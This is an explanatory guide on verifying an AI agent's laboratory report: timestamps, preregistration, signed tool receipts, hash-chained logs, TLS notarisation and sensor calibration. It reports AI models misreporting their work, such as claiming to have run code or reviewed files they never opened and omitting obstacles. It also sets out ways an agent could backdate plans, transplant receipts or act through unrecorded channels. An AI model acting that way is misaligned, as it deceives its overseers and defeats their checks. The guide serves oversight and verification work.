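Anyone can read a public append-only log, and its operator can add entries but cannot change old ones unnoticed. Web browsers already use such logs to catch falsely issued website certificates. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has designed a more general version called SCITT. The IETF's stated aim is to make it easier to audit signed statements about products in a supply chain, such as software, but a log of this kind could also hold the hash of an analysis plan:

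1. The laboratory signs a statement that contains the hash.
2. The log's operator, called a transparency service, checks the signature and its own rules for admission, and then adds the statement.
3. The service returns a signed receipt with the hashes that connect the statement to the log's current root.
4. A checker verifies both signatures and recalculates the root.
5. Outsiders who saved earlier roots confirm that the log still contains all the earlier entries.

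The last step protects against the operator, who could otherwise show one log to the laboratory and another to everyone else.

The SCITT standards are new. The IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* lists the architecture as RFC 9943, a Proposed Standard published in June 2026. In mid-2026, SCITT's programming interface was awaiting publication, and one receipt format was still awaiting approval. RFC 3161 is also a Proposed Standard. RFC 5816 updated it so that tokens can identify certificates using hash functions newer than SHA-1.

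### Which one to use

| | RFC 3161 authority | OpenTimestamps | Public log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | About a second | Hours; a day to be safe | Depends on the operator's clock |
| Cost | Free or a fee | Free | Depends on the operator |
| Privacy | The authority sees the hash | The servers see a disguised hash | Readers may see the signer and the whole statement |
| Whom to trust | The authority | Most of Bitcoin's miners | The operator, unless outsiders compare roots |
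| In twenty years | The certificate will probably have expired | Works if the .ots file is complete and the ledger survives | Works if someone has kept the log or its roots |

To show that a plan existed minutes before a data release, the manager needs an RFC 3161 token. A second timestamp from OpenTimestamps is free and protects against a dishonest authority, but it is less precise. A log is more useful when readers need to see every plan the laboratory registered.

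Certificates last only some years, so expiry is an ordinary problem. Adams and colleagues also consider certificates that the authority withdraws early. If the authority stops using a key and gives that as the reason, its earlier tokens remain valid. If someone has stolen the key, no token signed with it is reliable, because the thief can sign tokens with any past date. The authority's record of all the tokens it issued may help to separate real ones from forgeries. A token for the same file from a second authority may also help, since a forger would then need both keys.

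To keep a timestamp usable for twenty years, its owner has to renew it before the original method fails. Haber and Stornetta first proposed getting a new timestamp on the old certificate. In 1992 Bayer and colleagues corrected this by requiring the new timestamp to cover the document as well. The old certificate contains only the document's hash, so if someone later learns to make another file with the same hash, the certificate will fit both files.

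### No later than, and no earlier than

A timestamp shows that a file existed by a given time. The file may be much older, so Haber and Stornetta advise treating a timestamp only as evidence that nobody has backdated the document. To show that a file is not older than a certain time, its author can include something that nobody could have known before then, as kidnappers do when they photograph a hostage with the day's newspaper.

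A randomness beacon publishes unpredictable values on a fixed schedule and keeps the old ones, so anyone can look up when each first appeared. NIST's beacon publishes one every minute, and the drand network, run by a group of independent organisations, publishes one every three seconds.

Suppose the following happens in the laboratory:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:10:00 | A beacon publishes a value, which the agent copies into the plan |
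| 09:14:00 | An authority signs a token for the plan, with an accuracy of one second |
| 10:02 | A miner produces the Bitcoin block that contains the OpenTimestamps entry |
| 10:30 | The publisher releases readings.csv |

The beacon value and the token together show that the agent completed this file between 09:10:00 and 09:14:01. With OpenTimestamps alone and a two-hour margin, the latest possible completion time would be about 12:02, so the manager could not tell whether the plan existed before the data release.

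The beacon value shows only that the agent finished the file at 09:10 or later. The agent could have written the text a week earlier and then pasted in the value. This doesn't matter for an analysis plan, since an older plan is just as good. It would matter if the agent reported that it had inspected 100 rows of readings.csv that morning. A value pasted into the report would prove nothing about the inspection, but the manager could use the 09:10 value to choose the rows. The agent could not have known before 09:10 which rows to inspect, although it might have inspected the whole file earlier.

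### Checking statement (c)

The 09:14 token shows that the plan existed by then, but it doesn't show whether the agent had already seen the data. If the publisher had released readings.csv a week earlier, the agent could have tried several analyses, chosen the one with the most striking result and written a plan to match it, and the timestamp would still be genuine. The manager therefore needs separate evidence of when the agent could first access the data.

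A release after 09:14 is good evidence that the agent had not seen the data by then, if the publisher confirms the time and gave nobody an advance copy. If the data were already available, the manager needs an access record from a system that the agent cannot edit, such as a login page that recorded the agent's first download at 09:40. This record covers only the copies behind that login. Another website may have had the file, and if it was public for long enough, the model may have seen it in training. The safest arrangement is for a colleague to hold back the data until the agent hands over a timestamped plan.

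The manager should also read the plan. If it contains only "analyse the overnight temperatures", the agent could still choose any analysis after seeing the data.

Several AI studies from 2026 used external timestamps for their plans. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, timestamped the plan with OpenTimestamps before each step of a study on errors in legal texts, internet standards and research papers. The Bitcoin block came before the first results for four steps, but 5 to 22 minutes after them for three others. Gracia acknowledges that, for those three, only the study's own logs show the plan came first. OpenTimestamps always has to wait for a block, so a late block is not a sign of cheating. An RFC 3161 token requested at the same time would have fixed the plan's date within seconds, but the time of the first results would still have come from Gracia's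 logs.

*What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) registered hashes of its files with OSF, a public registry for research plans, at four points between 13 and 16 October. It kept the changes between those points in a private repository. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026) timestamped its plan and code with OpenTimestamps, and reports doing so before any of the AI models it tested had made a forecast. An outsider can confirm that the plan existed by the timestamped date, but can't rule out that someone had tried the models earlier.

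Panossian (2026) partly closes this gap in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, an experiment that tested whether the format of a written theory affects the program a language model builds from it. Panossian sealed the plan with an RFC 3161 token and three OpenTimestamps commitments. A later value from NIST's beacon then decided which format went where in each of 16 pairs and set the order of the 320 requests to the models. The assignment did not exist when the plan was sealed, so nobody could have fitted the plan to it. Someone could still have tried similar requests beforehand. Panossian also discloses three abandoned attempts to seal a plan before the final one, but readers cannot confirm that there were only three.

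### How to have predicted everything

Hidden attempts make a simple fraud possible. Suppose an AI company wants to show how well its agent predicts the answers to ten yes-or-no questions. The company writes out all 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible sets of answers, adds a random value to each, and uses OpenTimestamps to timestamp every set's hash for free. Once the outcomes are known, it reveals the set with ten correct answers and deletes the other 1,023. The hash matches, and the timestamp is genuine and earlier than every outcome.

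Even a few hidden attempts improve the odds. One set of pure guesses has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being perfect, while 64 different sets have a 1 in 16 chance of including a perfect one. In Todd's example, someone who knows what a future dispute will be about can timestamp just two conflicting chat logs and later produce the convenient one. An agent could do the same with twenty analysis plans.

The remedy is a public register that lists every commitment under the name of the person or organisation that made it. Readers would then see 1,024 entries for the same ten questions. *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment* (2025) keeps its forecasts for an underwater volcano private but publishes a hash of each in a public document. Readers can later ask for every forecast, including those that failed, and should count any the author refuses to reveal as failures. The register does not help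 if the author can make other commitments elsewhere under a different name.

In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) calculated how much secretly drawing several samples helps someone conceal flaws in a dataset. Their example is a private set of 1,000 test items for AI models, ten of them flawed. If the owner has to reveal a random 10%, the sample has a 0.35 probability of containing no flawed items. If the owner can secretly draw five samples and show only the one with the fewest flawed items, the probability rises to 0.88.

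In NoCherry, the owner sends hashes of all the items to several independent servers. A drand value that appears a few seconds later determines which items the owner must reveal. The auditor agrees on a name and number for the audit in advance, and each server accepts only one commitment for them. The auditor then checks directly with the servers what they registered, so the owner cannot abandon a bad sample and try again unnoticed. This works if at least one of the servers the auditor requires is honest, but the auditor must also know who owns each signing key, because anyone can create new ones.

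The strict timing makes some honest attempts fail. In one test, the program took the latest beacon value from a public relay that often ran late, and only 39 of 70 attempts succeeded at all three servers. An owner whose attempt fails at one server cannot simply start again, because the auditor couldn't tell the failure from a sample the owner wanted to hide.

### False content with a genuine timestamp

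RFC 3161 forbids the timestamping authority to examine the hash beyond checking its function and length, and Bitcoin's miners don't know what the hashes in their blocks represent. If the agent writes "The freezer stayed at −80 °C all night" in a file and records the file's hash in the Bitcoin ledger at 07:00, the manager learns only that the agent had made that claim by then. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, adds that an intruder who controls the recording software can timestamp a harmless message in place of the real one.

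Similarly, a timestamp on a downloaded web page shows that the user had the file, but not that the website ever displayed it. Aturban and colleagues found in 2017 that timestamping services accepted files and text but generally not web addresses, so the user has to download the page first and could change it before sending its hash. To show what the website displayed, the manager needs a snapshot from an archive.

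A timestamp limits when someone could have falsified a record. Haber and Stornetta give the example of a company that timestamps all its documents every day. If a few become important in a lawsuit years later, it is too late to change them undetected, and nobody knew which ones would matter when they were timestamped. Similarly, timestamping a laboratory freezer's temperature log at 07:00 would prevent anyone from changing the night's readings undetected after a sample was found spoiled at noon. It would not reveal a change made at 06:00 by someone who had already noticed that the freezer was warm.

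## Signed records of what an agent did

The laboratory manager still has to check statement (d), that the agent emailed the summary to three people. A hash and a timestamp can establish the summary's content and date, but they don't show that anyone sent it. AI models sometimes report actions they never took, so to check an action, the manager needs a record made at the time by something other than the model.

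In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model often wrote that it had run Python code, although it had no tool for doing so. When users asked for details, it sometimes described running the code on its own laptop.

Models have become far more capable since, but the problem remains. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026), the company's head of safety systems described the model as less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which steps it had taken. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol two months later. Its safety report, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found both models "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. Leaving out a fact can mislead as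 badly as making one up. If the agent reports that it sent the summary but omits that the mail server refused one address, the manager will assume that all three people have it.

Smyth and colleagues had twelve agents review sets of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent did not open every file, and about four out of five of these incomplete reviews came with a misleading report, which amounts to about 55% of all runs. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read everything. The researchers could compare each report with a record of the files the agent had opened, without judging its motives. Receipts allow the same comparison in everyday work.

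### What a receipt contains

A receipt is a signed record of one tool call. The agent's software carries out the call, so it can record the input and output before the model writes anything about the result. The fields below come from Basu's *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), and the values, for the laboratory's email, are invented.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 7f3a-19c2 | Lets the agent's report refer to this call |
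| Tool name | send_email | Identifies the tool that ran |
| Input hash | Hash of the addresses, text and attachment | Fixes what the model asked for |
| Output hash | Hash of the mail server's reply | Fixes what came back |
| Result count | 3 | Gives the number of results, here accepted addresses |
| Facts | status: accepted | Holds values that the software extracted from the reply |
| Timestamp | 09:14:02 | Gives the time on the software's own clock |
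| Duration | 150 ms | Gives the length of the call |
| Signature | 64 hexadecimal digits | Reveals changes to the fields it covers |

The input and output appear only as hashes, which keeps the receipt small and the email private. A checker who needs to know what the agent sent must get the email separately and hash it in the same canonical format.

Basu's system, NabaOS, compares an agent's answer with its receipts in four steps:

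1. The software carries out the tool call, signs a receipt and gives the model the output and the receipt's identifier, but not the signing key.
2. The model writes its answer and labels each claim as a direct result, an inference, a statement from an outside source, a report that nothing was found, or a claim without evidence. It adds the identifier of the receipt behind the claim.
3. A checking program looks up the receipt, verifies the signature and compares the claim's numbers and facts with the fields.
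4. The user receives the answer with a trust level beside each claim or paragraph.

The labels come from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which distinguishes perception, inference and testimony as sources of knowledge. The labels matter because different claims need different checks. If the model writes "the mail server accepted five addresses" and the receipt has a count of 3, the claim fails. "Nobody has replied" needs a receipt for an inbox search with a count of 0. For "the recipients seem pleased", the program can confirm only that the agent retrieved replies from them, so it marks the claim as an inference.

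Claude models supplied the labels about 92% of the time and open-weight models about 85%. NabaOS treats an unlabelled answer as having no evidence. This is a sensible default, but it makes the check less useful.

### How many false reports the receipts caught

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 invented scenarios in English, Hindi, Mandarin Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 600 were correct and 1,200 contained an inserted error.

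| Inserted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had found something | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact from the tool's output | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a direct result | 82.3% |
| A web source that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

NabaOS raised false alarms on 4% of the correct answers and added less than 15 milliseconds to each response. The best rival method, a classifier that looked for suspicious features in the answer, caught 68% of the errors and had a 10% false alarm rate.

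The paper gives an overall detection rate of 91%. But each type of error had 200 scenarios, so the overall rate should equal the plain average of the rates for the six types, which is 87%. The results by language do average 91%, so at least one of the two breakdowns must contain a mistake.

The program also missed 5.8% of the invented tool calls, which is odd because looking up an identifier that does not exist should always fail. The error probably occurs before the lookup, when the program works out which tool call a sentence refers to. This step is probably harder outside the test. Basu created the invented calls by inserting identifiers that matched no receipt, which is what the program looks for, but a real agent may write "I emailed the summary" and give no identifier. Basu acknowledges that real errors may be subtler and occur in different proportions.

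SAURON, a more thorough and more expensive checker by Sanayei and colleagues, compares an agent's steps with the final state of its files and accounts. In a different test, it caught 97% of inserted failures with 2% false alarms. It uses AI models to investigate, which costs about $3 per run with GPT-5.6 Sol. A laboratory could use receipts for every email and save SAURON for important results.

### Two weaknesses in the signature

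NabaOS signs its receipts with HMAC. The software hashes the receipt's fields together with a secret key, and a checker repeats the calculation with the same key. This protects the laboratory against receipts forged by its own model, which doesn't have the key.

A receipt made with a secret key doesn't help a journal editor who doubts the laboratory. The editor needs the key to check the receipt, and a match shows only that someone with the key made it. The laboratory has always had the key, so it could have made a false receipt. A digital signature would let the editor check receipts without being able to forge them, but the laboratory could still sign a false one.

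The other weakness is in the formula that Basu prints for the signature:

signature = HMAC(key, identifier | tool name | input hash | output hash | timestamp)

The paper's text lists the result count among the fields that the signature protects, but the formula leaves it out, along with the facts and the duration. Someone with access to the stored receipts could change a count from 3 to 5, and the signature would remain valid. The checking program takes the count from that field, so it would then accept a claim of "five addresses".

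The manager could still detect the change if the laboratory had kept the mail server's original reply, because the signature covers that reply's hash. The manager could confirm that the reply is genuine and recount the accepted addresses. The released program may also sign more fields than the printed formula includes. The omission doesn't affect the test results, because the scenarios involved false answers, not altered receipts. But anyone who relies on a receipt should find out which fields its signature covers, and developers should sign every field.

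### Tying a receipt to a claim

A genuine receipt can be attached to the wrong claim. If the agent emailed Monday's summary but forgot Tuesday's, it could put Monday's receipt in Tuesday's report, and the signature would still be valid. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, call this transplantation and designed a receipt to prevent it. A single hash covers four things:

- the exact words of the claim and their position in the agent's answer
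- the source passage behind the claim, with its position and its own hash
- the version of the source, and whether the agent had permission to read it
- the sequence of recorded events that led to the answer

Replacing any of the four changes the hash. The researchers made 1,280 substitutions, such as moving a claim to another run or swapping one version of a source for another. Their checker detected 1,275 of them and rejected about 0.3% of valid receipts.

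When the researchers moved claims between answers, the joint hash caught 99% of the substitutions. A system that stored good citations and a good log separately caught only 18%, and adding a shared run number raised this to 23%. Removing one check from the joint system cut detection of the corresponding type of substitution to between 2% and 6%.

In a further test, Hu and colleagues altered each of 16 valid receipts in nine structural ways, such as changing a hash, moving a quotation's position or reordering events. The checker rejected all 144 altered receipts. But when they paired the 16 original receipts with misleading claims that shared many words with the source, the system accepted every one.

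This happened because the system gives separate verdicts on integrity (whether these words came from this answer, this passage and this run) and support (whether the passage justifies the claim). In this test, it judged support by a crude rule that accepted a claim if at least half of its distinct words occurred in the passage.

Like fuzzy matching of quotations, this rule can miss a changed number. Suppose the agent writes "They may keep samples at −20 °C if they will analyse them within 300 days" when the guideline's limit is 30 days. By the rule's count, 12 of the claim's 13 distinct words are in the source sentence, so the claim passes with 92%. Its receipt can still be genuine, because the agent did write those words and cite that passage.

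Because the verdicts are separate, a developer can improve one without changing the other. On 384 human-labelled examples, a stricter support check that also looked for conflicting numbers, names and statements reduced the share of unsupported claims that got through from 32% to 7%.

Both verdicts depend on the recorder, which computes the hash from whatever it has recorded after the agent has answered. A record of a search that never happened would be hashed too, just as false entries passed the hash chain of Dai and colleagues. The method therefore suits a user who trusts the laboratory's software and wants to catch mix-ups or later changes.

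### Checking before the agent may stop

An operator can also use receipts to stop an agent from reporting success too early. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) tested evidence-carrying termination, in which an agent can declare a task complete only after a separate program has approved its evidence.

For statement (d), someone would first write a list of requirements with one entry per recipient. The agent would then submit a receipt for each. The program checks that the receipt exists, belongs to this task, records a successful call and is about the right person and date. If the answer contains a calculated value, such as the number of emails sent, the program recalculates it. If any check fails, the agent has to keep working.

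Liu added eight kinds of fault to each of 36 tasks, giving 288 cases in which the agent should not have stopped. One fault was an error message inside an apparently successful reply, such as an email service returning a success code with the words "recipient rejected". An existing completion check approved 252 of the 288, and Liu's program approved none. An AI model that read the whole record approved 56, and it did not approve half of the 36 runs that had no fault.

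In a second test, agents continued from unfinished work. With the new check, none of 66 runs stopped without enough evidence, compared with 40 of 66 under the existing controller. The agents also completed slightly more tasks with proper evidence, 97 of 132 compared with 92. The check added about 4,650 tokens and a quarter of a cent to each run.

The scores were perfect partly because Liu built most of the test's faults around requirements that the program checks. In a laboratory, the difficult part would be writing the list of requirements. If the list requires three emails but doesn't mention the attached summary, the agent may stop after sending three emails without it. Liu also warns that whoever controls the software that collects the evidence can fabricate a complete and consistent set.

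### Who signs the receipt

When the agent's own software issues the receipts, the operator controls the evidence. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) compares several projects that keep the signing key elsewhere.

| Signer | Example | Whose false account it can expose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's software | NabaOS | The model's | The operator can sign false receipts |
| A proxy between the agent and outside services | Pipelock | The model's, and that of the software running it | The operator usually controls the proxy too |
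| The service that receives the request | Sello | The model's, its software's and the operator's | The service has to take part |

A proxy is a separate program that passes on the agent's requests. It helps if an attacker takes over the agent but not the proxy, though it doesn't help against a dishonest laboratory that runs both.

Figuera's own design, Sello, gives the signing key to the receiving service:

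1. The agent presents a signed permission token that contains its owner's public encryption key. The agent can't substitute another key without breaking the token's signature.
2. The service carries out the request or refuses it.
3. The service writes a receipt with hashes of the input and output, the outcome and the time. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, and then signs it.
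4. The service adds the encrypted receipt to a public log.
5. The owner finds the receipts with a hash of the token, checks the signatures and decrypts them.

A receipt is about half a kilobyte and takes about half a millisecond to create. Someone who steals a service's key can write any date on a forged receipt but can't backdate its entry in the log. The owner therefore rejects every receipt logged after the service cancelled the key, but forgeries logged between the theft and the cancellation still pass.

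Receiver-signed receipts are the best of the three for a skeptical outsider, but in mid-2026 Figuera put Sello's adoption at zero. Services would have to do extra work to benefit other companies' customers. The Signet project already lets the receiving server sign its replies, although Figuera's comparison table doesn't reflect this. A service could also conspire with the agent's operator and sign a receipt for something that never happened. A false receipt would be harder to hide if the action supposedly involved several independent services, because some of their receipts would be missing.

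### From "sent" to "read"

Few mail servers will issue Sello receipts soon, but they already keep their own records. The manager first has to decide what "emailed the summary to three people" means, because a message can fail at several stages.

| Stage | Evidence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent called send | A receipt from the agent's software with the addresses and a hash of the attachment | The mail server rejects the message |
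| The mail server accepted it | The server's log entry, with its success code and message number | Another server refuses the message later |
| It arrived | The recipient's server log, or the message in the recipient's mailbox | It is in the spam folder |
| It was read | A reply that mentions something in the summary | The reader misunderstood it |

In the second stage, the laboratory's outgoing server usually accepts the message and passes it to each recipient's server. A server that replies with code 250 after receiving the message becomes responsible for delivering it or reporting a failure. Servers accept or refuse each address separately, so the agent's log may show a single "OK" even though a server refused one of the addresses.

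Suppose the laboratory's server accepts the message for all three addresses at 09:14, and the agent reports success at 09:15. At 09:17 a recipient's server rejects a misspelt address, and a failure notice arrives after the agent has finished. The receipt is genuine and the report was reasonable when the agent wrote it, but one person never got the summary. The manager should therefore wait a few hours and then check the sending account for failure notices. Finding none suggests that the message was delivered but doesn't prove it, because some servers silently discard suspicious messages.

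The recipient's copy can also help confirm what the agent sent. Many outgoing servers add a DKIM signature, which normally covers the message text and its attachments. Anyone can check it with a public key that the sender's domain publishes, as long as the recipient has kept the original message and the key is still available. A valid signature shows that a server with the laboratory's signing key handled this exact message. It does not cover the delivery instructions, so the manager can find out who received the message only from the recipients' mail servers or the recipients themselves.

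Automatic read receipts are weak evidence that someone read an email, because many people decline to send them and some mail programs send them when no one has read the message. Tracking images are also unreliable, because security software may load them before the recipient opens the email. If the manager needs to know that someone read the summary, the simplest way is to ask that person a question about it.

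Most people would take "emailed" to mean at least that the message reached the recipients' servers. If the agent doesn't know that, it should report only what it knows, such as, "At 09:14 our mail server accepted the summary for three addresses. No failure notice had arrived by 12:00."

### Missing records

All these checks begin with a record, so they can't reveal an action that wasn't recorded. To find out whether the agent also emailed a fourth person, the manager has to know that the set of records is complete.

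Numbering signed receipts consecutively lets a checker detect some missing ones. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post by the developer of a receipt tool, gives the example of an agent that acted three times. If its log contains only receipts 0 and 2, the checker reports that receipt 1 is missing, even though both remaining signatures are valid.

Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, also links the receipts in a hash chain, so nobody without the signing key can remove, insert or reorder earlier ones undetected. Each link covers the whole previous receipt, including fields the signature leaves out, so a hash chain would have protected the result count in all of Basu's receipts except the latest.

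Someone can still delete receipts from the end of the log without breaking the chain. If the last three of 40 receipts are deleted, the other 37 still form a perfect chain. To detect this, the manager needs the total or the latest hash from a place that the log's owner can't change. An hourly external timestamp on the latest hash would work if the manager keeps the timestamps, but someone could still delete receipts written since the last timestamp undetected. A final receipt that marks the end of the run also helps, because its absence shows that the log is incomplete.

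None of this reveals an action that never reached the recorder. Suppose the software issues receipts only for calls to the email tool, but the agent also has a command line and uses it to send the summary to a fourth person. The receipts for the first three emails would be numbered 0, 1 and 2, with no gap. A dishonest recorder can also skip an action and give its number to the next one. Sahu therefore says the format can support the claim that nobody has altered a log since its creation, but not the claim that the log covers everything the agent did.

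To support a claim about everything the agent did, the laboratory has to limit how the agent can act. It could block all outgoing email except through one mail gateway and keep the agent away from the gateway's settings and logs. The manager would then compare the gateway's list with the receipts, as in the teaching case by Zhao and colleagues. The agent might still send the summary through, say, a web form, so the laboratory would have to restrict the agent's web access too.

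Figuera points out that a public log's operator who holds twenty matching receipts could return only ten, and all ten would pass every check. The owner can guard against this by downloading the whole log, or by having services send each receipt to several independent logs.

### Proving what a website sent

The manager may also want to show an outsider what a website sent the agent, for example that the publisher's server returned version 4 of the guideline on 3 March. The agent's software could save the whole encrypted session, but the recording would not prove to anyone else what the server sent.

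Addresses that begin with "https" use an encryption protocol called TLS. At the start of a typical session, the server signs part of the exchange with its private key, which shows the agent's software that it has reached the real website. The two sides then set up shared temporary keys, which they use to encrypt the pages and protect them against changes. Because the agent's software has the same temporary keys as the server, it could make up a page and protect it the same way. A record of the session therefore can't prove to an outsider what the website sent, and HMAC receipts have the same weakness.

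TLSNotary and similar protocols add a notary to the session:

1. The agent's software and the notary each hold part of the client's temporary keys, so neither can use them alone.
2. They carry out the client's side of the encryption together, through a calculation that keeps each part secret from the other. The website doesn't need to change anything.
3. The agent's software commits to the session's content before it has enough of the keys to forge a reply.
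4. The notary signs the commitment without seeing the page.
5. The software later reveals the page, or only the relevant passage, and a checker compares it with the signed commitment.

The method needs more time and data than an ordinary visit, and it fails if the notary conspires with the agent's operator. A journal editor can avoid that risk by acting as the notary. The result shows that the server sent the text in that session, but the text can still be wrong, and other visitors may have received a different version.

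### Proving which program ran

In hardware attestation, a protected part of the processor hashes the program it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. A checker compares this hash with that of the published program. If they match and the hardware is secure, the operator has not replaced the receipt software with a version that writes false entries.

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular AI model produced a particular output without revealing the model's internal values. Such proofs are still slow. According to Basu, the zkAgent system takes minutes per query, and zkLLM is thousands of times slower than running the model normally.

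Both methods establish which program ran, but they don't show whether its answer is right. If an unmodified model writes "I emailed the summary to three people" without calling the email tool, a zero-knowledge proof will confirm that the model produced this false sentence.

### Draft standards and the EU's logging duty

Receipts do not yet have a common format. Sahu's August 2026 specification is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF. It expires on 17 February 2027 unless someone updates or replaces it. Its intended status is "Informational", so publication would not make it a standard. It cites seven other drafts for similar records. Some of these rely on a SCITT-type public log, while Sahu's receipts need no outside service, so that users can check them offline.

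The drafts also differ in how they link receipts. Sahu hashes the previous receipt exactly as the software wrote it. The others first convert it to a canonical format, and some remove its signature. A checker for one format therefore can't be used on another without changes. A laboratory that adopts receipts now should keep the original tool outputs and the checking program, because the format it chooses may not last.

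The European Union's AI Act requires logs but not receipts. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and other articles set a general minimum of six months for keeping the logs. Sahu notes that the Act prescribes no common record format that would protect the logs against later changes.

*Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence* argues that the Act in effect requires records that outsiders can check without trusting the operator. This goes further than the wording of Article 12, and the author, who develops a receipt tool, has an interest in a strict reading. The duty would probably not apply to the laboratory's agent, because the high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices.

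## Sensor readings: checking results in the physical world

Statement (e) in the laboratory's report is that the freezer stayed at −80 °C all night. The evidence for this has to come from a temperature probe's sensor readings, because no document or mail server can confirm it. Sensor readings are values that a physical instrument measures at stated times.

A software record may show that an agent set a freezer to −80 °C, but the freezer may not have reached that temperature. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of experiments run by AI systems, distinguishes between the conditions a system commanded, the conditions that occurred and the conditions an instrument measured. If someone leaves the freezer door slightly open, the setting can be −80 °C while the samples are at −65 °C and a badly placed probe reads −78 °C.

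### From the freezer to the report

Suppose the laboratory uses a platinum resistance thermometer, a common type of probe containing a platinum wire whose electrical resistance falls as the wire gets colder. The usual version has a resistance of 100 ohms at 0 °C, 72.3 ohms at −70 °C and 68.3 ohms at −80 °C. Seven steps lead from the temperature in the freezer to the sentence in the report, and each can introduce an error.

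| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Placement | Someone puts the probe in one spot | Beside the cooling element, the probe reads colder than the samples |
| Transducer | The platinum wire turns temperature into resistance | One extra ohm in the wiring makes −80 °C read as −77.5 °C |
| Calibration | A technician compares the probe with a better thermometer and notes the correction | The correction is years old or belongs to another probe |
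| Conversion | Electronics turn the resistance into a temperature | Software labels degrees Fahrenheit as Celsius, though −80 °F is only −62.2 °C |
| Storage | A logger saves each reading with the time | The clock is wrong, or new readings overwrite the start of the night |
| Transmission | The logger sends the readings to the laboratory's server | The connection drops, and the server repeats the last value |
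| Summary | The agent reduces the readings to one sentence | An average hides a warm hour |

Extra resistance makes the freezer look too warm, so the worst result is usually a false alarm. A probe beside the cooling element is more dangerous because it can hide a real problem. An average can also hide one. If the freezer spends eleven hours at −81 °C and one hour at −69 °C, the average is −80 °C. A signed and timestamped log can still contain any of these errors if they occurred before it was signed.

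### Calibration, traceability and uncertainty

The international vocabulary of measurement, published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML, 2012), defines calibration as a two-step process. A technician first compares an instrument's readings with the known values of a measurement standard, then uses the comparison to work out the correct value for later readings. If a temperature probe reads −79.4 °C when the standard is at −80.0 °C, the correction at that temperature is −0.6 °C.

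Measurement uncertainty describes how widely the possible true values spread around a result. Technicians usually calculate a standard uncertainty, which works like a standard deviation, and multiply it by a coverage factor. IAS (2022), which accredits calibration laboratories, defines this factor as a number larger than one that turns the standard uncertainty into an expanded uncertainty. The factor is usually 2. If the errors follow a bell curve, the resulting range contains the true value about 95% of the time.

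A result is traceable if a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" connects it to a reference, according to the official definition that NIST (2019) cites. Each calibration in the chain adds uncertainty. In a typical chain, NIST calibrates a company's reference thermometer. The company uses it to calibrate a working thermometer, and uses that one to calibrate its customers' probes. If these three steps have independent standard uncertainties of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.22 °C, the total is

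√(0.05² + 0.10² + 0.22²) = 0.25 °C

With a coverage factor of 2, the probe's certificate would give ±0.5 °C.

The agent's report may describe the probe as "NIST-traceable". NIST warns that having an instrument calibrated there is not enough, because traceability also requires the uncertainty, date and details of every calibration in the chain. A NIST test number doesn't prove traceability either. The manager should ask for the certificate and compare its serial number with the one on the probe. The certificate should also cover temperatures near −80 °C, since a probe that is accurate at room temperature can be wrong in a freezer.

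### Whether −70.3 °C meets a limit of −70 °C

From 1 April 2026, version 5 of the guideline requires the laboratory to keep plasma at or below −70 °C. Suppose the probe reads −70.3 °C one day in April, with an uncertainty of ±0.5 °C. The true temperature probably lies between −70.8 and −69.8 °C, so the reading does not show that the freezer met the limit.

The limit is 0.3 °C above the reading, which is 1.2 times the standard uncertainty of 0.25 °C. If the errors follow a bell curve, the probability that the freezer was too warm is about 12%. At a reading of −70.5 °C, it falls to about 2%. A cautious laboratory could decide in advance to accept only readings of −70.5 °C or colder. By the same reasoning, a reading of −69.7 °C would not prove that the freezer was too warm.

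At −80 °C, half a degree of uncertainty hardly matters, because the limit is ten degrees away. The probe's location and what happened between readings matter more. The claim "stayed at −80 °C" also can't be literally true, because the temperature always drifts a little as the freezer's cooling system switches on and off. The claim needs a range that the readings could support, such as "stayed between −82 and −78 °C".

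### What happens between readings

A freezer log with a reading every ten minutes can miss an eight-minute rise in temperature. If the freezer warms up from 02:11 to 02:19, the readings at 02:10 and 02:20 will both look normal. If such rises start at random times, the log will miss one in five on average. To catch every eight-minute rise, the logger has to take a reading at least every eight minutes. Some loggers also save the highest and lowest temperatures between readings.

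A short rise in air temperature may not harm frozen samples, because they warm more slowly than air. Some laboratories therefore put the probe inside a small block that warms at about the same rate as a sample. This gives a better estimate of the sample temperature, but it smooths out the brief peaks that would reveal a faulty door.

### Checking statement (e)

The manager can check the night's readings in five steps:

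1. Download the raw readings from the logger itself. A file from the agent may contain only a selection.
2. Look at where the probe is, check its calibration certificate and compare the logger's clock with a reliable one. A clock that missed the change to summer time is an hour out.
3. Count the readings. From 19:00 to 07:00, a reading every ten minutes gives 73. Look for gaps and for long runs of identical values.
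4. Compare the readings with those of a second instrument of another kind, with its own battery and calibration.
5. If it is safe for the samples, make a small known change and see whether the readings respond. The manager might open the door for twenty seconds at a time that nobody announced.

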